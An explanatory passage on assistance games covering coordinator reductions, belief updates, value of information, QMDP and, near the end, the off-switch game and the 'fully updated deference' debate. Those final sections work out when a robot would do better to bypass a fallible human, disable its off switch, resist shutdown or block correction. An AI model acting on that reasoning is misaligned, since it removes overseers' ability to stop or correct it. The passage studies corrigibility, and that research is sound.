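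In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator's hidden state must also include these private histories. Nayyar and colleagues define it as the state of the system plus each player's current observation and private memory. If each of two players gets one of two private signals in every round and remembers all of them, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of private histories after ten rounds, and each world state has to be paired with every combination. In an assistance game, the human learns θ at the start, and the private information doesn't grow after that. The kitchen with 20 world states and 3 values of θ still has 60 hidden states after ten rounds, the same number as in the POMDP for a human with fixed habits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as an exponential reduction in complexity relative to a general Dec-POMDP.

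### How many instructions the coordinator can give

The hidden states are no more numerous than before, but the actions are. With a fixed human, the robot has |Aᴿ| actions to choose from. The coordinator also has to choose a decision rule. It can pick any of |Aᴴ| human actions for the first value of θ, any of |Aᴴ| for the second, and so on, which gives |Aᴴ| multiplied by itself |Θ| times. The number of coordinator actions is therefore

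|Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ|.

In the cooking game, each player can prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing, so the two recipes give 4² · 4 = 64 possible instructions. With four actions for each player, the number grows as follows.

| Possible values of θ | Decision rules for the human | Coordinator actions | Robot actions if the human is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 256 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4 |
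| 10 | 1,048,576 | 4,194,304 | 4 |

Each additional value of θ multiplies the number of decision rules by four. In the office-supplies example, θ can be any number from 0 to 1, so there are infinitely many decision rules even though the human has only three actions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced problem has a much larger action space and may still be very challenging. Malik and colleagues consider the reduction usable only for very small games, because the time exact POMDP algorithms take grows exponentially with the number of actions. They derive a modified update that avoids listing the decision rules. The 2016 reduction is weak as a practical method. Its value is mainly theoretical, because it shows that a problem with two decision-makers has the same solutions as a problem with one.

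### What the players must agree on beforehand

Both players can compute the coordinator's instructions only if they have the same coordinator strategy in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this condition, saying that the optimal policy pair is the best the human and the robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human observes θ, and that finding this pair is not the same as solving the game in the real world. Their conclusion adds that the reduction assumes one can program both players, which is "clearly infeasible in reality", though they suggest the reduction might help train people to be better teachers.

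The agreement has to come before she observes θ, because raising her left hand means tea only if she would have raised her right hand for coffee. If she privately settles on "left for tea" after learning that she wants tea, the robot can't know that this is her rule.

The hand-raising game has two equally good codes. If the guest uses "left for tea" and the robot assumes "left for coffee", it waits, serves the wrong drink and earns −1 − 10 = −11. If each of them picks a code by tossing a coin, they match half the time and average (9 − 11)/2 = −1. They would average 0 if the robot ignored her hands and served a drink immediately. Like the rescuers who face a large penalty for splitting up, they can be better off not using the useful information they have. Computing an optimal policy pair does not help here, because there are two and each player might compute a different one. Hadfield-Menell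 and colleagues leave the choice among several optimal pairs to future work.

Letting the players adjust to each other does not reliably solve the problem either. Suppose the guest always raises her left hand and the robot always serves tea at once. The robot can't gain by watching her hands, since they carry no information, and she can't gain by signalling, since the robot doesn't look. Neither can improve alone, so the pair is an equilibrium, but it earns 0 on average when 9 is possible. Garrido-Merchán proves that in games with a shared reward, every optimal pair is an equilibrium, but an equilibrium can fall short of the optimum by any amount. Nayyar and colleagues similarly point out that a common procedure, in which one player at a time switches to a best response until nobody can improve alone, does not in general find the best policies for the team.

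The task can sometimes supply a code for what the human wants. Reaching for the coffee grinder is useful to a coffee drinker whether or not anyone is watching, so a robot can start by assuming that the human acts as if she were alone, and the two can refine their policies from there. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of assistance games in which one round of best responses from such a starting point reaches an optimal equilibrium. This starting point doesn't help when the signal is a raised hand, because a guest acting alone would have no reason to prefer either hand and the robot would learn to ignore both.

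Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat agreeing on policies as a separate problem from computing them. In their many-round variant of the game, they first imagine a "meta-player" who chooses both policies, then remove it. The human runs the meta-player's algorithm and plays her half of its choices, while the assistant uses a general-purpose algorithm to learn from its rewards how to respond to her. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the pair loses little without the meta-player as long as the human's algorithm seldom switches policies and the assistant adapts quickly when it does.

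The guarantee compares the pair's total reward with 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Over n rounds, the shortfall grows roughly as n^(3/4). It grows only as √n if the two agree before play on a code that lets the human spell out a new policy for the assistant through a sequence of actions. For 10,000 rounds, the shortfalls are 1,000 and 100, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, so prior agreement still helps considerably even when the players can learn. It is an open question whether they can reach the √n rate without such agreement. The result also requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm, which few real users would do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave to future work the case that the 2016 game describes, a long interaction under one fixed preference.

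## Why is the robot's belief all it needs to remember?

A robot that sees the current world state s and keeps a belief b, which gives a probability b(θ) to each value of θ, can get as much reward on average as one that remembers the whole history. The game lets the robot's policy depend on the whole history, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. After asking the tea-or-coffee guest ten questions, the robot could have heard any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of answers, and its policy could prescribe a different response to each.

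A summary of the history is called a sufficient statistic for control if it has this property. Ronald Fisher introduced sufficiency in the early 1920s for the related problem of estimating an unknown quantity from data. A summary is sufficient in Fisher's sense if, once the summary is known, the probabilities of the remaining details of the data don't depend on the unknown quantity. For example, the number of heads in twenty tosses of a coin is sufficient for estimating the coin's bias, because once that number is known, every possible order of heads and tails is equally likely, whatever the bias.

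A summary for control must keep the information the robot needs to choose actions. This includes whether the guest already has her drink, even if that tells the robot nothing about θ. The robot can also forget parts of θ that don't affect the reward. Suppose θ also included the guest's favourite colour, and she mentioned it while answering. A summary that left out the colour would not be sufficient for estimating θ, but it would be sufficient for choosing a drink, provided that her taste in colours was unrelated to her taste in drinks.

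### How an action changes the belief

Suppose the robot has belief b in world state s and takes action aᴿ. It then sees the human take action aᴴ and the world move to s′. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each θ by the probability of these events under that θ, and divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

b′(θ) = b(θ) · π(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) / Σ b(θ̃) · π(aᴴ | s, θ̃) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), summed over every possible value θ̃.

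The factor T does not depend on θ, so it cancels, which leaves

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π(aᴴ | s, θ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is why the cupboard door that sometimes sticks was no further evidence once the robot had seen the guest reach for it. The robot's own action drops out as well, since it appears only in T. The robot chose that action using what it already knew, so it can't learn anything about θ from its own choice.

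The general rule for POMDPs has an extra step. Because the hidden state may change between observations, the robot has to add up the probabilities of all the ways it could have reached each state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in a corridor with four positions, of which the third is the goal. The robot can recognise the goal, but the other three positions look the same, and at first it considers them equally likely. It tries to move east, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes it west. If it runs into the end of the corridor, it stays where it is. If it doesn't see the goal after this attempt, its probabilities for positions 1, 2 and 4 become 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second attempt without seeing the goal, they are 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. In an assistance game the robot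 can see s, and θ never changes, so it doesn't need the extra step.

Because θ is fixed, a value whose probability reaches 0 stays at 0. Probabilities often reach 0 when the human follows one of the coordinator's decision rules, because π(aᴴ | s, θ) is then 1 for the values of θ to which the rule assigns aᴴ and 0 for the rest. The update sets the probabilities of the other values to 0 and rescales the remaining ones without changing their ratios. If three values have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rule assigns the observed action only to the first two, their new probabilities are 0.625 and 0.375.

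### The tea-or-coffee belief

The guest's answers are right with probability 0.9, so each one shifts the robot's belief but leaves some uncertainty. The robot starts at 0.5 for tea. If it asks and hears "tea", the two products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for tea and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for coffee, and the probability of tea becomes 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If the second answer is also "tea", the products are 0.81 and 0.01, and the probability rises to 0.988. If the second answer is "coffee" instead, the products are both 0.09, and the probability returns to 0.5.

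Each "tea" answer multiplies the odds in favour of tea by 9, and each "coffee" answer divides them by 9. If d is the number of "tea" answers minus the number of "coffee" answers, the odds are 9ᵈ to 1, and the probability of tea is 9ᵈ/(1 + 9ᵈ).

| "Tea" answers minus "coffee" answers | Probability that she wants tea |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.012 |
| −1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 0.999 |

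The robot's belief does not depend on the order of the answers or on their total number. The sequence "tea, coffee, tea" produces the same belief as a single "tea". After ten questions, the 1,024 possible sequences produce only 11 different beliefs.

The robot does not need to remember how many questions it has asked. Each one reduced the total reward by 2, and no later action can undo that. But if the guest left after a fixed number of rounds, the robot would need to know how many remained. The round number would then affect what can happen next, so it would belong in the world state s.

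### Why the rest of the history adds nothing

*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) gives two conditions under which a summary can replace the history. It has to be enough to predict the expected reward of each action, and enough to predict its own next value. A summary meets the second condition if it predicts the next observation and the robot can update it without looking back at the history. For a human with fixed habits, three formulas show that the pair (s, b) qualifies:

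- The expected reward of aᴿ is Σ b(θ) · R̃(s, θ, aᴿ), summed over θ, where R̃ is the reward averaged over what the human might do.
- The probability that the robot next sees aᴴ and s′ is Σ b(θ) · π(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), also summed over θ.
- The new belief b′ follows from b, s and aᴴ by the update rule.

None of the formulas contains anything from earlier rounds. Two different histories can end in the same world state and the same belief. With one round left, each action then has the same expected reward after both histories, so the same action is best. With two rounds left, each action has the same expected reward now and leads to the same new pairs (s′, b′) with the same probabilities. The most the robot can earn from each new pair depends only on that pair, as the one-round case showed, so the same action is again best. The same argument works for any number of rounds. In an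 endless game with γ below 1, the conclusion still holds because rewards in the distant future count for so little.

Some simpler summaries fail these conditions. The guest's latest answer fails because the histories "tea" and "coffee, coffee, tea" end with the same answer, but the probability that she says "tea" next is 0.82 after the first and 0.18 after the second. The more likely drink is not enough either. A robot that remembers only "probably tea" can't tell how far to lower the probability of tea after a "coffee". It should fall to 0.5 if it was 0.9, and to 0.9 if it was 0.988. Kaelbling and colleagues also object to using the most probable state, because an agent has to take its own uncertainty into account to know when to ask for directions or read a map.

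The proof assumes that the human's next action depends on nothing hidden except θ. If that is false, the robot's belief about θ may not be enough. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot infers a person's goal with the same kind of update. A person can pursue one goal in several ways, so the robot has a set of policies for each goal and uses their equally weighted average as the human model. This average is exact if the person may switch policies at every step, but not if she sticks to one.

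Suppose half of all tea drinkers always raise their left hand and half always raise their right, while coffee drinkers pick a hand at random each time. Three left hands in a row have probability 1/2 for a tea drinker and 1/8 for a coffee drinker, so the probability of tea should rise from 0.5 to 0.8. The averaged model gives each hand a probability of 1/2 for both kinds of guest, so a robot using it would stay at 0.5 however long it watched. Making the guest's habit part of the hidden state fixes this, because the robot then keeps probabilities for her habit as well as her drink.

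### A decision process with nothing hidden

Since (s, b) is enough for choosing actions and the robot always knows both s and b, it can treat the pair as the state of an ordinary MDP, in which nothing is hidden. For example, a robot that is unsure what the guest wants still knows that it assigns a 90 per cent probability to her wanting tea.

The rewards and transitions of the new MDP come from the three formulas. At "not served" with a belief of 0.9, serving tea earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 on average. Asking earns −2 and moves the belief to 0.988 with probability 0.82, or to 0.5 with probability 0.18. Weighted by probability, the new beliefs average 0.9, the same as the old belief, and this holds for every question. The robot can expect a question to make it more certain, but it can't expect the question to raise its belief in tea.

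Write V(s, b) for the most the robot can expect to earn from a given state and belief. It satisfies

V(s, b) = max over aᴿ of [ Σ b(θ) · R̃(s, θ, aᴿ) + γ Σ P(aᴴ, s′ | s, b, aᴿ) · V(s′, b′) ],

where the first sum runs over θ and the second over everything the robot might see next. P is the probability from the second formula, and b′ is the belief after the robot has seen aᴴ.

Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that the reward in such a problem looks strange, because the agent seems to earn reward just for believing that it is in a good state. But a robot can't earn reward by persuading itself that the guest wants tea, because the update rule determines its beliefs. If the model behind the rule is correct, a robot that is 90 per cent sure the guest wants tea will be right nine times out of ten, so the reward calculated from the belief is the true expected reward.

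This way of solving the problem is much older than the assistance game. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits Striebel with proving that the probabilities are sufficient for a wide class of control problems. Around the time of Striebel's proof, Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, was among the first to formulate POMDPs with a fixed number of rounds. Smallwood and Sondik then showed in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) that, when finitely many rounds remain, the best achievable payoff is a convex, piecewise-linear function of the probabilities. With one action left, for example, serving tea is worth 20p − 10 and serving coffee 10 − 20p, where p is the probability of tea. The larger of the two values forms a V with its lowest point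 at p = 0.5, where the robot is most uncertain. Kaelbling and colleagues brought this work from operations research into artificial intelligence.

### What the human needs to know

So far the human has had fixed habits. If she chooses her policy together with the robot's, the same proof applies to the imaginary coordinator, whose decision rule for the human replaces π in the three formulas. The best instruction therefore depends only on the world state and the coordinator's belief about θ, which is also the robot's belief because both have seen the same events. Corollary 1 of the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues states that some optimal policy pair depends only on the current state and the robot's belief.

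The human's action also depends on θ, because she applies the decision rule to her own θ. So in this optimal pair, the robot's action is a function of (s, b) and the human's is a function of (s, b, θ). Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also write her policy in this form, reasoning that the robot's belief affects its behaviour and so matters to her choice.

Laidlaw and colleagues assume for simplicity that the human's policy depends only on (s, θ). They also make the stronger claim that the 2016 paper shows that an optimal policy of this kind exists. Corollary 1 does not show this, and a small example proves that such a policy does not always exist.

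Suppose the guest in the hand-raising game may want tea, coffee, cocoa or water, with equal probability, and the rewards are the same as before (10 or −10 for serving, −1 for waiting). The world state is "not served" until the robot serves something. With two signals per round and four drinks, the pair need two rounds to identify the drink. In the first round, the guest raises her left hand for tea or coffee and her right for cocoa or water. In the second, she raises her left hand for tea or cocoa and her right for coffee or water. The robot then knows which drink she wants and serves it, so the total reward is −2 + 10 = 8.

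A guest who wants coffee raises her left hand and then her right. Between the two rounds, s and θ stay the same and only the robot's belief changes, because it has ruled out cocoa and water. Her action therefore has to depend on that belief. If she follows a deterministic rule based on (s, θ), she raises the same hand in every round, and the robot learns nothing from the second signal. It can then separate the drinks into two groups at most, and will serve the correct drink half the time. The pair's best average is −1 + 0 = −1.

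A guest who ignores the belief can do somewhat better by acting at random. Suppose she always raises her left hand for tea and her right for water, and tosses a coin in each round to choose a hand for coffee or cocoa. A robot that waits twice can serve tea after two lefts, water after two rights, and coffee otherwise. It will be right 62.5 per cent of the time and average 0.5. No random rule of this kind can average 8, because the robot would have to identify every drink with certainty in exactly two rounds. For that, there must be at least one drink for which the guest always raises one hand and then the other.

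The mistake probably matters little for Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, because they look for the best response to a fixed human model, which does not need to be optimal. And in Minecraft, each block the human places changes the world state, so s already contains a partial record of what she has told the assistant. Their claim would also be true of the four-drink game if s included the round number, as it does in the office-supplies example. The human could then use one rule in the first round and another in the second without considering the robot's belief.

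### When less than the belief is enough

The robot can forget most of its belief once it can learn nothing more about θ. In the deployment phase of the 2016 office-supplies game, for example, the robot works alone, so its belief b stays the same, and so does the mean reward function, Σ b(θ) · R(s, aᴿ; θ). That function is all the robot needs to remember about θ.

Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper uses the mean θ instead, but the text leading up to it uses the mean reward function, which is more accurate. The two give the same result if the reward is linear in θ (a straight-line function), as in the office-supplies example, but can differ greatly if it isn't. Suppose a guest wants either no sugar or two sugars in her tea, with equal probability, and the robot earns 10 for the exact number and 0 otherwise. The mean θ is one sugar, so a robot that acts on it will serve one sugar and always earn 0.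 The mean reward function gives 5 for no sugar, 0 for one and 5 for two, so a robot that maximises it will serve either none or two.

Any reward can be written as linear in θ if θ is a list with one entry for each candidate reward function, 1 for the true candidate and 0 for the others. The mean of θ is then the list of the candidates' probabilities, which is the belief itself. Acting on the mean of θ instead of the full belief therefore saves memory only if the reward is linear in a small set of numbers.

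While the robot can still learn, as in the tea-or-coffee problem, it needs to remember more than the mean of θ. Suppose one robot in the office-supplies example is certain that θ = 0.5, while another thinks θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If they have to act now, both should make 50 of each item. But if the human is about to reveal θ, the second robot should wait if it can, because it could then make 90 of the item she cares about. The first robot would gain nothing by waiting. The mean is 0.5 in both cases, so a robot that remembered only the mean could not tell whether to wait.

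### How large a belief can be

Although the belief is sufficient, it can be large, and the new MDP can be hard to solve. Even if the original POMDP has finitely many states, a belief can take a continuous range of values. With two possible values of θ it is one number between 0 and 1, and with n values it is n − 1 numbers. Monahan notes that a policy for an ordinary MDP can be written as a table with one action per state, whereas a policy for a POMDP has to cover a continuum. The tea-serving robot can avoid the continuum because it can reach only the beliefs 9ᵈ/(1 + 9ᵈ) from its starting point, but few problems are this simple.

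A belief can also take up more room than the history it summarises. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) notes that the complete history of actions and observations is always a valid summary, so a robot never has to store its belief explicitly. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, and a list with one probability for each would have far more entries than the observable universe has atoms. The complete record of a thousand rounds contains only two thousand actions and about a thousand world states, each a grid of 1,100 blocks with the players' positions and inventories.

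## Why would the robot pay to learn what the human wants?

Asking the tea-or-coffee guest what she would like lowers the robot's reward by 2, and her answer adds no reward by itself. A robot that starts with a belief of 0.5 should still ask, because it can then serve the right drink more often. Programmers sometimes give a learning agent extra reward for exploring, but an assistance game doesn't need this because the expected reward from an action already includes V(s′, b′), the most reward the robot can expect from then on, given what it has learned.

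Write p for the probability that the guest wants tea, and p₁ and p₂ for the robot's new probability after she answers "tea" or "coffee". While she has no drink, V(p) is the largest of four numbers:

- 20p − 10, for serving tea
- 10 − 20p, for serving coffee
- −2 + P("tea") · V(p₁) + P("coffee") · V(p₂), for asking
- −1 + V(p), for waiting

Waiting is never the best action, since −1 + V(p) is always less than V(p). Asking is best when the robot's expected reward after hearing the answer is more than 2 higher than its expected reward from serving a drink at once.

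### Why free information cannot hurt

A plan specifies the robot's first action and its response to everything it might see afterwards. Each plan has one expected reward if the guest wants tea and another if she wants coffee, and this pair of numbers is the plan's α-vector. For "serve tea" it is (10, −10). The plan's expected value at belief p is the average of the two entries, weighted by p and 1 − p, so its graph against p is a straight line.

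The robot picks the plan that is best for its current belief, so V at each p is the height of the highest line there. V can bend upward where one line overtakes another, but never downward. It is therefore convex, meaning that a straight line drawn between any two points on the curve never passes below it.

Information has value because V is convex. The robot's possible beliefs after a question average out to its old belief, so the average of V over the new beliefs is at least V at the old one. For example, suppose the guest's answer moves the robot from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. If the robot then has to serve a drink, it earns 8 on average from either new belief, compared with 0 from 0.5, so the answer is worth 8 before subtracting any reward lost by asking. It is also common sense that an answer can't lower the robot's expected reward if asking takes nothing away, since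 the robot can always ignore it.

Information is worth nothing when one plan is best whatever the robot hears, because all the new beliefs then lie on the same straight piece of V.

### The tea-or-coffee game with one question

Suppose the robot may ask at most once. If it asks and then serves the drink the guest names, its expected reward is −2 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 6, whether she wants tea or coffee. The plans without waiting are as follows.

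| Plan | Value if she wants tea | Value if she wants coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Serve tea | 10 | −10 |
| Serve coffee | −10 | 10 |
| Ask, then serve what she names | 6 | 6 |
| Ask, then serve tea regardless | 8 | −12 |
| Ask, then serve coffee regardless | −12 | 8 |
| Ask, then serve the other drink | −10 | −10 |

The last three plans are never best, and adding a wait to any plan lowers both its entries by 1. That leaves serving tea (10, −10), serving coffee (−10, 10) and asking (6, 6). If p is the robot's belief that the human wants tea, serving tea has an expected reward of 20p − 10, which exceeds 6 when p is above 0.8. By symmetry, serving coffee is better than asking when p is below 0.2. The robot therefore asks when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and otherwise serves the drink the human more likely wants.

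Before subtracting the question's cost, the answer is worth 8 − |20p − 10| when p is between 0.1 and 0.9, and nothing outside that range. At p = 0.85, hearing "coffee" would still change the robot's choice, but she is so unlikely to say it that the answer is worth only 1, less than the question costs. At p = 0.95, the robot would serve tea even after hearing "coffee", because its belief in tea would still be 0.68. So the robot may stop asking while it is still unsure. It asks only if the answer could change its action and the expected improvement covers the cost.

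Allowing a second question widens the range of beliefs at which asking is best to about 0.16 to 0.84. A robot that leans toward tea can now ask, serve tea if she confirms it, and ask again if she doesn't. This plan has α-vector (7.6, 2.4). From a starting belief of 0.5, however, further questions don't help. After one answer, the robot can serve the named drink for an expected reward of 8. Another question would reduce the reward by 2, and no drink gives more than 10, so asking again could not beat 8.

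### A shortcut that puts no value on evidence

QMDP is the shortcut that makes the tea-serving robot wait forever, by assuming that all uncertainty will vanish after one step. Robotics researchers also call it hindsight optimization.

The shape of V explains this failure. A robot that knows what the guest wants earns 10, so V is 10 at both ends, p = 0 and p = 1. QMDP in effect replaces V with the straight line between these two points and values every future belief at 10. Because V is convex, this line never lies below it, and QMDP overestimates the value of uncertain beliefs. At p = 0.5, the true value is only 6. The straight line also gives evidence no value, since its average height over the new beliefs equals its height at the old one. If waiting reduced the reward by 3 instead of 1, QMDP would choose to ask, but only because asking would then be the way to put off serving that loses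 the least reward.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, used the shortcut to help people steer a robot arm with two joysticks. It suits this setting because every joystick movement is evidence about which object the person wants to grasp. Javdani and colleagues argue that users would probably be frustrated if the robot also acted to gather information.

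Javdani and colleagues compared their system with a conventional one that predicts which object the person most likely wants and assists movement toward it. The conventional system gives more assistance the more confident its prediction is, so it gives little when the prediction is uncertain. The QMDP robot chooses its movements by weighting every possible goal by its probability, so if moving forward brings it closer to all the objects, it moves forward even when the person's goal is uncertain.

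Ten people with experience in robotics used both systems to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They finished faster and gave less joystick input with the QMDP system, and both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.006 and p = 0.021). Yet they tended to prefer the other system. When they rated on a seven-point scale whether they would like to use each system, the QMDP system averaged 4.1 and the other 4.9. When they compared the two directly, on a scale from 1 (the other system) to 7 (the QMDP system), the average was 2.9. These preferences were not statistically significant, and ten people are too few to establish which system users prefer, but Javdani and colleagues had predicted that people would prefer the QMDP system.

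Participants felt less in control, and one disliked the sense that the robot had a mind of its own. Some pushed against its movements. The system's cost function already included a penalty for departing from the user's command, so either the penalty was too small or it measured the wrong thing. Good planning can't make up for something the designers left out of the cost function. Even so, hindsight optimization later brought significant gains in a feeding task, according to *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020).

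### One policy for learning and acting

Many systems first estimate a reward function from answers or demonstrations and then maximise the estimate. Shah and colleagues (2020) compare this two-stage approach, which they call reward learning, with an assistance game, in which a single policy decides at every step whether to ask or act. Their small kitchen examples show what the single policy can do that the separate stages can't.

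One advantage is that the robot can do useful work before it asks. In one example, the human wants a pie but is away and can't yet say which filling she prefers. The robot makes the crust, which every pie needs, and asks about the filling later. Similarly, a robot that expects the tea-or-coffee guest in five minutes can boil the water now. A system that has to finish learning before it acts would have to wait for her or guess.

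Under the single policy, the robot also asks a question only when the answer could change what it does. Shah and colleagues' robot needs to know how the human disposes of spoiled food only if some of the ingredients have gone bad. Suppose this happens one time in ten and each question reduces the reward by 2. Asking at the start reduces the reward by 2 every time, while asking only after finding bad ingredients reduces it by 0.2 on average. A robot with a separate learning stage cannot wait in this way, because the stage ends before the robot has looked at the ingredients. If it chooses questions in that stage by how much they reduce uncertainty about θ, it may even ask for the guest's favourite colour, though no answer would change the drink.

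*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) applies the idea to an assistant that advises a person instead of acting for her. The assistant is uncertain about her reward function and her biases, the systematic ways her choices fall short of her aims. It learns about both while giving advice, so it can focus on the uncertainty that affects its next decisions.

Separate stages do let engineers inspect the estimated reward function before any robot acts on it. A combined policy is also harder to compute, because planning has to cover every answer the human might give later.

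### Keeping options open

A robot that can't ask what the human wants may still benefit from preparing to find out. Turner and colleagues call games in which the human reveals θ all at once "delayed-specification games." Their central theorem splits the robot's expected reward into two parts. The first is the reward the robot collects before the revelation, averaged over all candidate reward functions. The second depends on where the robot is when θ is revealed, and measures how well it could then pursue whichever function turns out to be true.

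Suppose the driver can hand out leaflets while she waits for a customer. In a suburb, leaflets earn her 3 a minute, and an average customer who calls while she is there is worth 5. At the station, leaflets earn 1 a minute and an average customer is worth 20. If a customer calls with probability p each minute, the reward Turner and colleagues derive for staying in one place is 3(1 − p) + 5p in the suburb and (1 − p) + 20p at the station. The station is better once p exceeds 2/17, or about 12 per cent.

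Turner and colleagues developed the model to explain how an agent could avoid damaging side effects that nobody thought to mention in its reward function. One of their test environments contains a crate that the agent can push into a corner but can't get out. Pushing it there makes every goal that needs the crate elsewhere harder to reach, so an agent that expects to learn its true goal later has a reason to go around the crate. They also rewrite the optimal objective as the average reward minus a penalty for losing such options, relative to those the agent would have had under a baseline policy such as doing nothing. The penalty has weight p/(1 − p), which is 1/9 if p is 0.1 and 1 if p is 0.5.

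In this model, the revelation comes no matter what the agent does. Turner and colleagues warn that without this assumption, keeping options open could be dangerous. An agent that shares an environment with people might stop them from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current objective, or it might wander too far for them to reach.

### Letting the human switch the robot off

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot would let people stop it. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell her what it intends to do and wait for her to allow the action or switch it off.

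A rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Suppose U is either 10 or −10. Acting at once has the α-vector (10, −10), switching off has (0, 0), and waiting has (10, 0). Waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot gives both values of U some probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any belief about U and note that it is an instance of the theorem that free information has non-negative value. The robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive, because she switches it off when U is negative.

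Waiting can help the robot because her decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the event would carry no information about U, and waiting could never beat the better of the other two choices.

The benefit of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it can become negative if the human makes mistakes. If she makes the right decision with probability 0.9, the α-vector for waiting is (9, −1).

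| Probability that U = 10 | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

With the fallible human, the robot should wait only if its probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. Below 0.1 it should switch itself off, and above 0.9 it should bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't understand driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

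They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π̇ for the rate at which this probability rises with U. The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

Δ = σ² · E[π̇] − |μ| · P(C),

where C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The second term is what her interference would cost if it were as random as lightning. The first is the benefit of her knowledge, which is large if the robot is uncertain and her decisions depend strongly on U.

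In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Exaggerating that uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) agrees that a system must represent uncertainty in order to defer, but argues that a single precise utility function is too simple a description of what people want.

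The game also assumes that the human sees everything relevant. Suppose the labels on two tins have been swapped and only the robot knows. The robot reaches for the tin marked "coffee" to make the tea the human wants, and she switches it off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that the human's missing information gives a robot new reasons to disable its switch, even if she is perfectly rational. It also finds that some simple remedies can backfire.

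### What happens when the robot has finished learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of their model, which is that the robot's only source of information is the human's decision about the switch. With another source available, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and decide for itself. In the example with a probability of 0.7, if finding out the true value of U elsewhere reduced the robot's payoff by c, the robot would earn 7 − c. Waiting for the human who never errs earns 7, so the robot has no reason to bypass her. But waiting for the fallible human earns 6, so the robot does better to disable the switch if c is less than 1.

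Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this concern into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the objection along with an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. According to the objection, a robot that is unsure what people want does better to refuse to be switched off, observe them to learn all it can, and then pursue the resulting goal. Once it has learned all it can, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to defer. The robot can foresee this, so it may resist being switched off from the start.

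Russell replied that "keep observing" is also an action, so the off-switch argument applies to it. The robot should announce that it intends to keep observing and let the human object, unless it is already certain what she would decide. He sees no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. He also argued that a robot should start from a weak prior that doesn't rule out what people really want, so it should never become certain of something badly wrong. Even if the prior excluded people's true preferences but included others only 0.1 per cent off, he said, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit.

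Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops learning when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. The tea-serving robot, for example, stops learning and serves at a belief of 0.9. Yudkowsky also expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would leave the robot's average estimate far from human values, however much evidence it had seen.

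The post concludes that the dispute depends on whether a robot could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct. This seems right. If the robot's model is accurate, bypassing the fallible human when the penalty is below 1 is better for her on average, because the robot maximises her reward. Losing the off switch then matters little. But people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the model is wrong, and the robot uses that same model to calculate whether to ignore them.

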